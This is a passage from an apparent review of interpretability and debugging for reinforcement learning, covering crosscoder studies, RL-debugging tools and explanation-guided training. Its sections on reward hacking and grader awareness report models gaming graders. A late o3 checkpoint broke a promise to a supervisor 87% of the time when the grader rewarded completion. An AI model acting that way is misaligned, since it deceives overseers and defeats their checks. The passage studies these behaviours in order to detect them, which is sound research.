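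The early plateau came from a learning rate that decayed towards zero, so Du and colleagues restarted from there and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model in that test, and the wrapper rate reached 0.983. If the test again had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more of them than the base model did. This is a modest gain in reasoning, and very little of it had appeared in the first 600 steps.

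### Features that seem to carry over to other tasks

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues used crosscoders to study why models trained only on maths with reinforcement learning often improve at other subjects too, whereas models trained by *supervised fine-tuning*, copying a stronger model's worked solutions, often get worse at them. They trained the same base models with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 78.5% to 51.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5%.

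In a middle layer, the crosscoders found many features almost unique to the fine-tuned models but few unique to the models trained by reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the training method alone, but they used a learning rate 50 times higher for fine-tuning, which would by itself tend to change a network more.

The researchers also trained a crosscoder at each fifth of the run and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under fine-tuning, the list stayed much the same. Under reinforcement learning, lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until late in the run. The researchers infer that the features were continually reorganising, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, they warn that feature numbers don't correspond between separately trained crosscoders, yet they don't explain how they matched features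 across these checkpoints. Second, if hardly any features are specific to the trained model, the top 50 are nearly tied, so small errors could reshuffle the list even if the network had stopped changing.

To find the features behind the wider improvement, Shi and colleagues took questions from five non-maths tests that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests, 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of those questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

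The choice of questions weakens this evidence. The trained model had answered all of them correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. On two further tests, amplification fixed about 24% of the base models' errors on LogiQA and about 28% to 33% on PIQA. Random guessing would have fixed about 25% on LogiQA, which offers four answers per question, and about 50% on PIQA, which offers two. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

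Both studies found that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts features the base model already has. Du and colleagues found that most of the amplification happens in the first 50 steps, while Shi and colleagues found turnover almost to the end of training. This difference may be partly because Shi and colleagues measured only the middle layers, where Du and colleagues found little drift.

The two papers also describe the important features differently, one as formatting and the other as a general mechanism for reasoning across tasks. Both descriptions could refer to the same kind of feature, since Shi and colleagues selected features by their effect and did not report what text activates them. Qwen3-4B's largest improvement outside maths was on CommonsenseQA, where its score rose from 20.1%, about what guessing would achieve with five options, to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 77.6%,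 did not improve. A model that starts at chance may know many of the answers but lack a reliable way of selecting one. Scoring the interventions both strictly and leniently, as Du and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Du and colleagues relate their results to a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) hold that it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, a process called *elicitation*. Shao and colleagues (2026) found that even spurious rewards can improve accuracy, which is hard to explain if the reward is teaching mathematics. Wen and colleagues (2025), however, argue that rewards for correct answers do encourage correct reasoning, and Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in their ProRL study that prolonged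 training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

To test whether training gave a model new solutions, researchers usually sample the base model many times. Du and colleagues did this with 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model's most probable answer to each problem was wrong, but the model answered correctly after training. Random samples from the base model were correct 23.5% of the time, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 samples each. For these problems, training made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

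Showing the base model a few worked examples improved its score almost as much as reinforcement learning did on easy problems, but much less on hard ones. On GSM8K, the examples raised its score from 0.396 to 0.748, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.760. On the harder MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.360 to 0.614, while the examples raised it to only 0.452, about a third of that gain.

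Du and colleagues also isolated a small set of features that seem to support arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features hardly changed it. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34 from training. These features fade over the course of a response in the base model but stay active in the trained model. So a feature can exist before training and still not be usable, because the model has not learned when to keep it active.

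The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so in the strictest sense no solution is ever new. Reliability can also matter as much as novelty. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete about 60% of attempts. Training elicited steps the model could already do, but the model can now do a task it almost never completed before.

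A more direct test would look for features that did not exist in the base model. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for this, with target features known in advance, but report no results from it, so it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning creates new features. Their short runs on small models are also weak evidence about frontier models, which train for much longer.

### Spotting reward hacking in the activations

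The most practical reason to track features in these models is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that works while the model is still writing. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, and trained SAEs on the activations of both. A linear classifier at each monitored layer then estimates, for each token, the probability p that it came from the hacking copy. The detector averages over tokens and layers:

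P(hack) = average over layers of (average over tokens of p)

It raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

They tested the detector on copies it had not seen, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. On the mixtures and the full hacking copy, the detector's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across three model families. Its average reading generally rose with the share of hacking examples, so it might also detect a gradual change over a training run. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the first tokens would suit Llama but not Qwen.

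These models copied hacks from examples instead of discovering them through reinforcement learning, where the signal could look different. The classifiers also learned to tell two copies of a model apart, rather than hacks from honest answers, so they may partly detect the style of the hacking examples. Because the experiment treats GPT-4o's reading of the answers as the truth, it can't show that the detector catches anything a reader of the output would miss.

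That last point applies to many training runs. Suppose a faulty maths grader also accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and the model learns to copy it. A probe may separate copied answers from those the model worked out almost perfectly and still be useless, because a one-line program can compare the two numbers. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the model's responses to its training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it had learned to output only an answer inside its tags. A plot of response length is enough to reveal this. Simple hacks like these are also the most likely to appear, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

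Activations become more useful when a model's output looks normal. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, reports that the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, not always in its written text, and that this *grader awareness* increased during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence from the activations. Probes on Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction sharpened over training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which is stronger evidence than a probe score alone.

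### Siding with the grader

A model that is aware of a grader may be trying to do what the developers want or what the grader rewards. These usually coincide during training, so both aims lead to the same behavior. Pong presents the same problem because the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always level. The solution in Pong is to place the ball and paddle at different heights, and the solution here is to test the model in cases where the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

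Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, do this by changing what the model has learned about its grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards, say, double quotation marks in code and the developers prefer single ones. A second copy gets the reverse. Neither set of documents describes how a model behaves. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use double quotation marks:

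gap = rate (grader wants them, developers don't) − rate (developers want them, grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. The opposition matters because in early trials with documents about a single party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so the method could not be used to tell whom they were serving.

They applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding habits, six pairs drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones in every pairing with the grader. It changed little in the pairings without the grader, so a growing ability to absorb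 the documents is unlikely to explain the rise. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

A second experiment examined honesty instead of coding habits. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
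|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when its documents stated that the grader rewards honesty. An ordinary honesty test given under that belief would have suggested that training had improved the model. The pattern was the same in a test where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

Reading the model's written reasoning would not have revealed the trend either. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

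To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose loyalties they knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They suspect that this training had not fully worked. The method also found a larger average gap in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, at 86 points compared with 33 in the original.

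All four o3 checkpoints come from one run, and the honesty experiment compares only two of them, so how fast the tendency grows is uncertain. The fine-tuning also changes the model it is meant to measure. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, argues that developers should audit checkpoints for this tendency during training, not only after deployment. The full procedure needs 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, which takes too much compute to run continuously. Developers could instead log a probe for grader awareness throughout the run and do the behavioural test only at checkpoints where the probe's reading jumps. This would work only if the probe's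 reading rises along with the grader gap, and checking that would require measuring both on the same checkpoints.

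## Finding faults during training: automatic checks and studies with people

A probe for grader awareness looks for one particular problem, but training runs also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as an exploration rate that falls too fast or a reward that the program computes wrongly. These mistakes usually make the agent learn badly without crashing the program, and an engineer has to work out why. One of Dao's arguments for explaining agents during training was that it would help engineers find such errors, and several groups have built tools for this purpose.

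### How RLExplorer turns symptoms into warnings

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that attaches to a training program and records its states, actions, rewards, weights and action probabilities. The tool periodically checks these records against what a healthy run should look like. Some checks run only early in training, when the agent should be exploring, others only near the end, when it should have settled down, and the rest throughout. If a check fails, the tool warns the engineer during the run and lists possible causes and remedies.

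One check follows the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With two actions, H is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if the policy picks one of them 99% of the time. It should start high and fall gradually. Another check passes a fixed batch of states through the network before and after an update, and compares the old action probabilities p with the new ones q:

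D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

A change from 50:50 to 70:30 gives a D of 0.09, and a change from 50:50 to 80:20 gives 0.22. The default limit is 0.1, so only the larger jump triggers a warning.

| Symptom | Default test | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal entropy | Entropy stalls, rises, drops sharply or fluctuates | Wrong targets or gradients, exploration has stopped, learning rate too high |
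| Large jump between updates | D above 0.1 | New data very different from the old |
| Repeated actions | More than 10 identical actions | Agent stuck in a poor strategy |
| Repeated states | Same states recur in the last fifth of episodes | Agent stuck, needs more exploration |
| High uncertainty | Outputs vary by more than 0.5 when random units are switched off | Missing exploration, wrong gradients |

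One of the faults used to evaluate RLExplorer came from a Stack Overflow post about a DQN agent learning CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The program never made the random moves that DQN relies on for exploration. RLExplorer identified the missing exploration, which the post's accepted answer also gave as the cause. It also reported abnormal entropy and high uncertainty, which make sense because an agent that never tries other actions has little experience of them. Wrong gradients can also produce both symptoms, so the symptoms alone would not have identified the cause. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that a warning does not always point to the right cause.

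Fixed limits can also flag good behaviour. A competent Pong agent may hold its paddle still for more than ten steps while the ball is far away. Engineers can adjust the limits, but they need to know what is normal for their task.

Most of the checks use behaviour and training statistics. The rest examine the network's weights, gradients and activations for signs of malfunction, not for what the features represent. Like rank and dormancy alarms, these checks could miss the paddle shortcut in Pong.

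### Two evaluations of RLExplorer

Bouchoucha and colleagues first tried RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow. The programs contained 12 faults, because a Pong program had two, and RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of them, which is the 83% they reported. It missed a wrongly computed discounted reward and a missing activation function. For the discounted reward, it did warn that uncertainty was not falling and that the reward was far below the maximum, so the engineer would have known that something was wrong.

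With only 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 52% to 98%. The sample also covers few tasks, since nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole. A larger problem is that the detection rate ignores false alarms, so a tool that warned about everything would also score well. RLExplorer occasionally reported extra faults that the posts did not mention. The researchers judged these relevant to the main fault, but they did not measure false alarms systematically. Running RLExplorer on correct programs would show how often it raises them. The tool added 16% to training time on average.

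In the second evaluation, 15 practitioners debugged a CartPole program in which the researchers had planted five faults. Each person worked by hand for 15 minutes and then with RLExplorer for another 10. They found an average of 0.87 faults by hand and a further 3.13 with the tool, hence the claim that it finds 3.6 times as many. Everyone found at least one fault with RLExplorer, including the six people who had found none by hand.

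Everybody debugged by hand first, so they already knew the program when they started using RLExplorer. A control group that kept working by hand for the last 10 minutes would have shown how many faults people find just by having more time. The order may also have made RLExplorer look less useful, since people could have found the easiest faults before they used it. But the difference is large, and familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain all of it.

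The choice of faults is a more serious limitation. All five were of kinds that RLExplorer checks for, such as a target network that never updates. The researchers had also marked where the faults were in the code, to save time. The study therefore shows that the warnings help people identify what is wrong once they know where to look, but it doesn't test whether the warnings help them find the location.

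### Newer checkers and quieter faults

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, studied faults between the program that runs the environment and the program that trains the agent. They trained PPO agents on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passed between the two programs, for example by replacing an observation with the previous one. Unless every value was wrong, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten healthy runs caught at most 21%. Returns vary so much between healthy runs that the effect of a small fault does not stand out.

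The successful method was a *step ledger*, a record kept on both sides of the boundary and compared step by step. It caught all 585 faulty runs in which the researchers used it, identified the step and field where each fault began, and raised no false alarms. This is not very surprising, because a fault of this kind is by definition a difference between the two records. The ledger added only about 3% to training time on the one task where the researchers measured it. They compared the records after each run and left checking during the run to future work.

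Most of these faults did little harm to the policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks on the learning curve, 723 produced agents that scored within or above the normal range. But the faults often corrupted the record of the experiment. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero in Pendulum, where the best possible return is zero, the logged score was perfect, while the agents' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. A surrogate model fitted to the same rewards would have had the same error.

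*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 779 language model training runs on an arithmetic task, 768 of them with one of 16 injected faults. The paper's system, RFT-FM, learns what healthy runs look like from statistics such as reward, entropy and response length, then flags runs that deviate and identifies the likely fault.

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
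|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault (F1) | 88% | 74% |
| Naming its type (macro F1) | 86% | 42% |

The detection scores are hard to interpret because only 11 runs were healthy. A detector that flagged every run would get an F1 of about 98%. The published precision and recall are more useful. They imply that RFT-FM caught 252 of 320 obvious faults and 263 of 448 subtle ones, with one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs. If one run in ten had an obvious fault in practice, the system would catch about 8 faults per 100 runs and raise about 8 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be wrong.

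It is also unclear whether such systems work on new programs. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) points out that many fault-diagnosis methods are trained and tested on runs of the same programs. Zhang and colleagues' runs all come from one task, so their method may not work on others. RFT-FM also tries to repair the faults it finds, but its changes made the run less abnormal in only 46% of cases.

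*FARL* (2026) treats a diagnosis as a prediction to test. A language model reads the learning curves, the optimiser's statistics and individual episodes, then proposes a cause and predicts what a particular change should improve. If a robot touches an object but rarely moves it to the target, the reward may favour approaching the object over keeping contact with it, or the robot's observations may make the target hard to locate. A controlled comparison can help to distinguish these causes, a step that RLExplorer leaves to the engineer.

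### Visual tools

Other tools are meant to help a person diagnose faults. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several interfaces that display an agent's policy during or after learning. One of them, DQNViz (2019), has four linked views, which show overall statistics, epochs, trajectories and segments of trajectories. It was built for a single environment with a few discrete actions.

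*ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool meant to give engineers situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what has happened across many runs and how behaviour is changing. The tool reads training logs and compresses each episode into a small curve, or "squiggle", so that similar behaviour produces similar shapes. Plotting the squiggles in order shows when a new strategy appears. For an agent that learned to swing a pendulum upright, the plots and videos showed that it first used two swings and later only one. A two-legged walker kept returning to failed gaits late in training, and its behaviour changed quickly from episode to episode. Saldanha and colleagues took this as a sign that the learning rate was too high, but do not report a run with a lower one.

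RLInspect (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) collects plots of states, actions, gradients and rewards in one interactive report. The authors demonstrate it on a single CartPole run in which the gradients almost vanished between episodes 666 and 672. They blame this for a drop in performance, but their plots show the agent's confidence falling from about episode 650, before the gradients vanished. An earlier problem may have caused both the vanishing gradients and the drop in performance.

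The confidence measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. RLInspect converts Q-values into probabilities, scales their entropy to between 0 and 1, and subtracts the result from 1. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, confidence is 0.16. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the difference 10 and raises confidence to 0.999, although the agent would still choose the same action. Kalra and colleagues argue that confidence approaches 1 as a healthy agent converges, but it may not if two actions are almost equally good.

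The evidence for ReLVis and RLInspect consists of use cases that their developers worked through. These cases show that the tools can display something interesting, but not that they help engineers find faults. Showing that would require giving the same faulty runs to people with and without the tool.

### Controlled tests of explanations

Some researchers have tested explanations this way. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, showed saliency maps to students. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of how an agent changes during training. Their agent was a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They passed its transcripts through a different language model, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more or less common over the run, and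 grouped these into plain descriptions, such as "adopts an imperial persona". In a separate method, language models summarised the transcripts and directly proposed ways the agent had changed.

In the test, 32 people read pairs of short excerpts and judged which came later in training, with and without a description to guide them. Accuracy rose with 7 of the 12 descriptions based on features, but with only 1 of the 6 based on summaries. The effects ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28. The figures for individual descriptions are rough because the 277 responses were spread over all 18.

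Three developers of the game environment had earlier rated the summary-based descriptions the most helpful. An explanation that experts like may therefore not help much with a specific task, although short excerpts put descriptions of long-term strategy at a disadvantage.

Yan and colleagues also compared a run that improved with one that stalled, in which the agent had not learned to properly use the command that ends a phase of the game. A feature for that command differed between the two runs from step 6, while their rewards differed only from step 9. An engineer would want such an early, specific warning, but the researchers found it after both runs had ended, and two runs can't show how often it would mislead. Counting how often the agent used the command might have worked just as well.

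No study has yet compared many explanation methods on the same set of faults. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to do this with a benchmark called EvalXRL. A coding agent based on a language model will receive a broken agent and one explanation method, and will try to repair the agent. The score is

(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance of a healthy agent − performance when broken)

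limited to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 0.60 with no explanation at all, the method gets credit for only 0.15. Rachum and colleagues expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They had no results when they published the plan in August 2026, and a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person.

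### What people infer from watching an agent learn

People who teach robots often see only the robot's behaviour. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied how observers interpret it. They interviewed nine people, then showed six videos to each of 34 others. Three videos followed a simulated cleaning robot through the early, middle and late stages of learning to cross a room, and three followed a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine to a target. After each video, the observers estimated how much the robot had learned and described its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

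This produced 816 written answers, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements. In many of these, observers described the robot much as they would a person, saying that it remembered where obstacles were, reasoned about the room or wanted to work efficiently. In the interviews, one person thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety as such.

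Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to the 816 answers and identified three common misreadings:

- Observers took exploration for randomness or for a complete lack of learning. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all".
- They overlooked gradual progress, or concluded from a new mistake that the robot had lost what it knew.
- They thought that the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared more about avoiding furniture than about finishing the job.

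A teacher who makes these mistakes might interrupt a robot that is learning well. But the paper does not say how many observers made them, and on average the observers' estimates of progress rose from stage to stage and followed the robots' actual learning curves. The observers also noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that the order later reversed. Some of the apparent misreadings may also be correct, because an agent that has learned almost nothing does choose more or less arbitrarily, and exploration in these algorithms is partly random by design.

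### A signal for learning that doesn't show

The remedy proposed in *Grounding Insight* is a signal, also called Insight, that the robot could express as something like an "aha" moment. It comes from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent predicted and the value implied by what happened next:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Insight is the average size of this error over the last N steps, ignoring its sign:

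Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

If the last five errors were 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and −1, Insight is 0.3. The sign doesn't matter because an agent can learn as much from a result that is worse than expected as from one that is better.

Hilpert and colleagues simulated the signal for a cleaning robot in a room of 8 by 8 squares, using a table of Q-values instead of a neural network. Insight peaked many times before the robot began to collect noticeably more reward. On successful routes, the peak then moved backwards from the exit towards the start, as the value of reaching the exit spread to earlier squares. The signal continued for a while after the robot's behaviour stopped changing, which shows learning that an observer could not have seen. It was strongest when the robot broke a vase, and stayed strong for vases because the robot learned to avoid them and so rarely updated those values.

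But a large error is not always a sign of learning. If a square gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random, the error there stays close to 1 even when there is nothing left to learn. Failing agents can have the largest errors. Bu and colleagues' guard stopped runs whose Q-values or critic loss had grown out of control, and critic loss is calculated from the squares of these errors. A robot in such a run would seem to be having repeated insights while its training was failing.

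The signal has only been simulated, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. A useful test would show teachers both agents that are learning slowly and agents that are failing, because a signal that makes people more patient with both would not help them find faults.

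## Feeding explanations back into training

Dao's last complaint about earlier explanation methods was that they did nothing to improve the agent. Researchers have since used explanations to decide which experiences an agent replays, where its episodes start, which task it practises next and how much reward it gets.

If the agent learns faster when explanations are fed back into training, the explanations may not be the reason. Any rule that favours some experiences over others changes the mix of training data, and that alone can help. A good control would replace the explanation with a random choice and keep the rest of the procedure the same, but most of these studies don't have one.

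### Replaying the snapshots

In *relevant experience replay*, Dao uses DRL-Monitor's snapshots to choose training data. Every 256 steps, the monitor refits its sparse model to the latest 256 experiences and tags the ones the model keeps. Each training batch then contains 32 tagged experiences and 32 untagged ones. If 500 of the 10,000 experiences in the replay buffer are tagged, the agent replays a tagged experience 19 times as often as an untagged one.

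Dao tested this with Double DQN on 11 Atari games, comparing it with ordinary replay and prioritised replay, which favours experiences with large prediction errors. The agents with tagged experiences learned faster in several games, including Boxing and Breakout, and about as fast in the rest. In Pong and Freeway, ordinary replay already did about as well as possible.

The dissertation reports an average improvement of 47% over ordinary replay, but the formula behind this figure is odd:

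ratio = (score with tags − human score) / (score with ordinary replay − human score)

If a human scores 30, ordinary replay 32 and tagged replay 34, the ratio is 2, so a gain of two points counts as a doubling. If the three scores are 100, 50 and 75, the ratio is 0.5, so a 25-point gain looks like a loss. The individual learning curves are better evidence, but most come from single runs of 12 million steps.

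Dao repeated the experiment five times for Boxing and Enduro, and an analysis of variance gave p-values of 0.00008 and 0.0012. If that analysis covered all three methods, it shows only that at least one of them differed, which could be prioritised replay, since it did badly. Dao attributed its poor performance partly to the small replay buffer, which held a hundredth of what Mnih and colleagues stored. The results may therefore not apply to agents with buffers of ordinary size.

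The study had no control with random tags. The monitor tends to keep examples that differ from one another, so half of each batch may simply have been more varied than usual. A rule that tagged dissimilar screens without modelling the Q-values might have worked as well. The learning curves also measure training in steps of play, which leaves out the computation needed to refit the monitor.

The experiment also didn't settle the earlier diagnosis of MsPacman, that the replay buffer held too few negative rewards. Dao gave every agent a reward of −1 for losing a life, which happens when a ghost catches it, but trained no agents without this penalty for comparison.

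### Snapshots against forgetting

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. Dao studied this in Catcher, where the player catches falling fruit, and Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Every 25,000 steps the game became harder, with faster fruit or narrower gaps.

At the end of each stage, the monitor permanently stored its snapshots, along with the penultimate-layer activations l that the network computed for them. Later training included an extra loss,

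L = Σ (l − g(s))²

where g(s) is the network's current activations for the stored screen s. This loss discourages the network from changing how it represents old situations. The agent also kept practising its Q-values on the snapshots, which made up about 3% to 7% of the experience from each stage.

This agent scored higher than one trained with Meta-Experience Replay, an existing method for preventing forgetting, and it kept improving at earlier stages while practising later ones. When Dao removed the extra losses and continued training, performance dropped sharply on some stages.

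That drop is evidence that the losses help, but not that the snapshots were well chosen. Practising on any sample of old screens should reduce forgetting, and Dao didn't try a random sample of the same size. The main comparison also uses just one training run per method. The stages differ only in speed or gap size, so much of what the agent learns in one carries over to the next.

### Giving a new agent an expert's memories

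Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) included a random control in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*. Their agent combines a network with a small memory of states that are hard for the network to evaluate. After training, the agent plays a test episode, and the researchers list the memories that contributed more than half of a value estimate, each with its action and value. A person can read the list as a summary of the strategy. A new agent can also use the list, adopting the listed action and value whenever it comes close to a listed state.

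In two grid worlds, new agents with such a list solved the task in about 250 episodes, much faster than agents without one. A control group that received the same number of memories, picked at random from those used in the test episode, learned only slightly more slowly, so most of the benefit came from having some of an expert's memories, regardless of which ones. The selection mattered more in a continuous version of MountainCar, where the random lists worked much less well.

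The expert was the best of 12 agents in the grid worlds and the best of 50 in MountainCar, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The new agents therefore benefited from a long search that their learning curves don't include.

For the grid worlds, Blakeman and Mareschal also made lists at earlier points in the expert's training. These lists still sped up learning, but the new agents usually ended up with lower scores. An accurate explanation of a half-trained policy can still be bad advice, which is a risk for any method that feeds explanations back during a run.

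### Restarting from critical moments

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, start with an agent that has stopped improving. They train a second network, called a mask network, which can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. It receives the agent's reward plus a small bonus α for each replacement:

R′ = R + α × (1 if the action is replaced, 0 if not)

The mask network learns to replace actions that make little difference and keep the important ones. The state where it is least likely to replace the agent's action is treated as the most critical in the episode. Training then resumes with PPO and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Some episodes start from a critical state and the rest from the usual starting point.

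One of the controls restarts from randomly chosen states the agent has visited, and another simply continues training with PPO. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Task | Before | More PPO | Random restarts | Critical restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
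| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware evasion | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

In the four MuJoCo tasks, random restarts achieved 86% to 94% of the improvement and extra PPO training did about as well, so the explanation added little. In the other four tasks, random restarts achieved at most 42% of the improvement and made network defence worse, so the choice of state seems to matter there. The malware result is less certain because the standard deviation was about as large as the advantage over random restarts.

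An earlier method that started every episode from a critical state reduced the driving score to 7.6, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes from critical states gave the best results.

The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state. It also needs an agent that already visits most of the states a good policy would visit, so it is unsuitable for the beginning of training. Cheng and colleagues also point out that restarting from a critical state teaches an agent little if it already handles that state perfectly.

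### Choosing the next task from weight changes

*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent's learning process to choose what the agent practises. Its main test is ALFWorld, a simulated household where a task such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere breaks down into subtasks. After each update, the method represents the policy network as a graph whose nodes are the network's units and whose edges show how much each weight changed.

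A second network, the predictor, takes this graph and estimates the agent's learning progress on the subtask:

progress = return after the update − return before it

If the return rises from 0.30 to 0.45 on one subtask and from 0.90 to 0.91 on another, the agent should practise the first more often. The method usually picks subtasks by predicted progress, but sometimes at random. A third network, the explainer, identifies the weight changes that matter most to the prediction.

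The resulting agent completed 80% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 4% for PPO and 22% for the best vision-language model tested. It first practiced finding and picking up objects, and later cleaning and heating them.

Dividing tasks into subtasks and practising them in a sensible order could account for much of the large improvement over PPO, so the improvement doesn't show that the graph helped. The missing control is a curriculum that picks subtasks by their measured progress. Ao and colleagues already measure this progress to train the predictor, so the control would need neither the graph nor the explainer.

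They tried replacing the explainer with two existing ones, and the success rate fell to 64% with one and 52% with the other. The drop is hard to interpret because, in the published algorithm, the predictor guides the choice of subtasks and nothing uses the explainer's output. The published algorithm may leave out a step, or the drop may come from variation between runs, which can't be ruled out because the comparison has no error bars.

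Across six standard control tasks and three learning algorithms, agents using the method scored higher in 11 of 18 comparisons and lower in 7, with 10% to 20% fewer training steps.

### Probes as a source of reward

In a language model, a probe can supply the reward itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking facts during training is expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, label a set of examples, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce the labels.

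Two of the probes locate factual claims and estimate whether they are false. When they flag a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and substance. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

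The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training accounts for only part of this:

- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **13 points** came from fixing individual claims.
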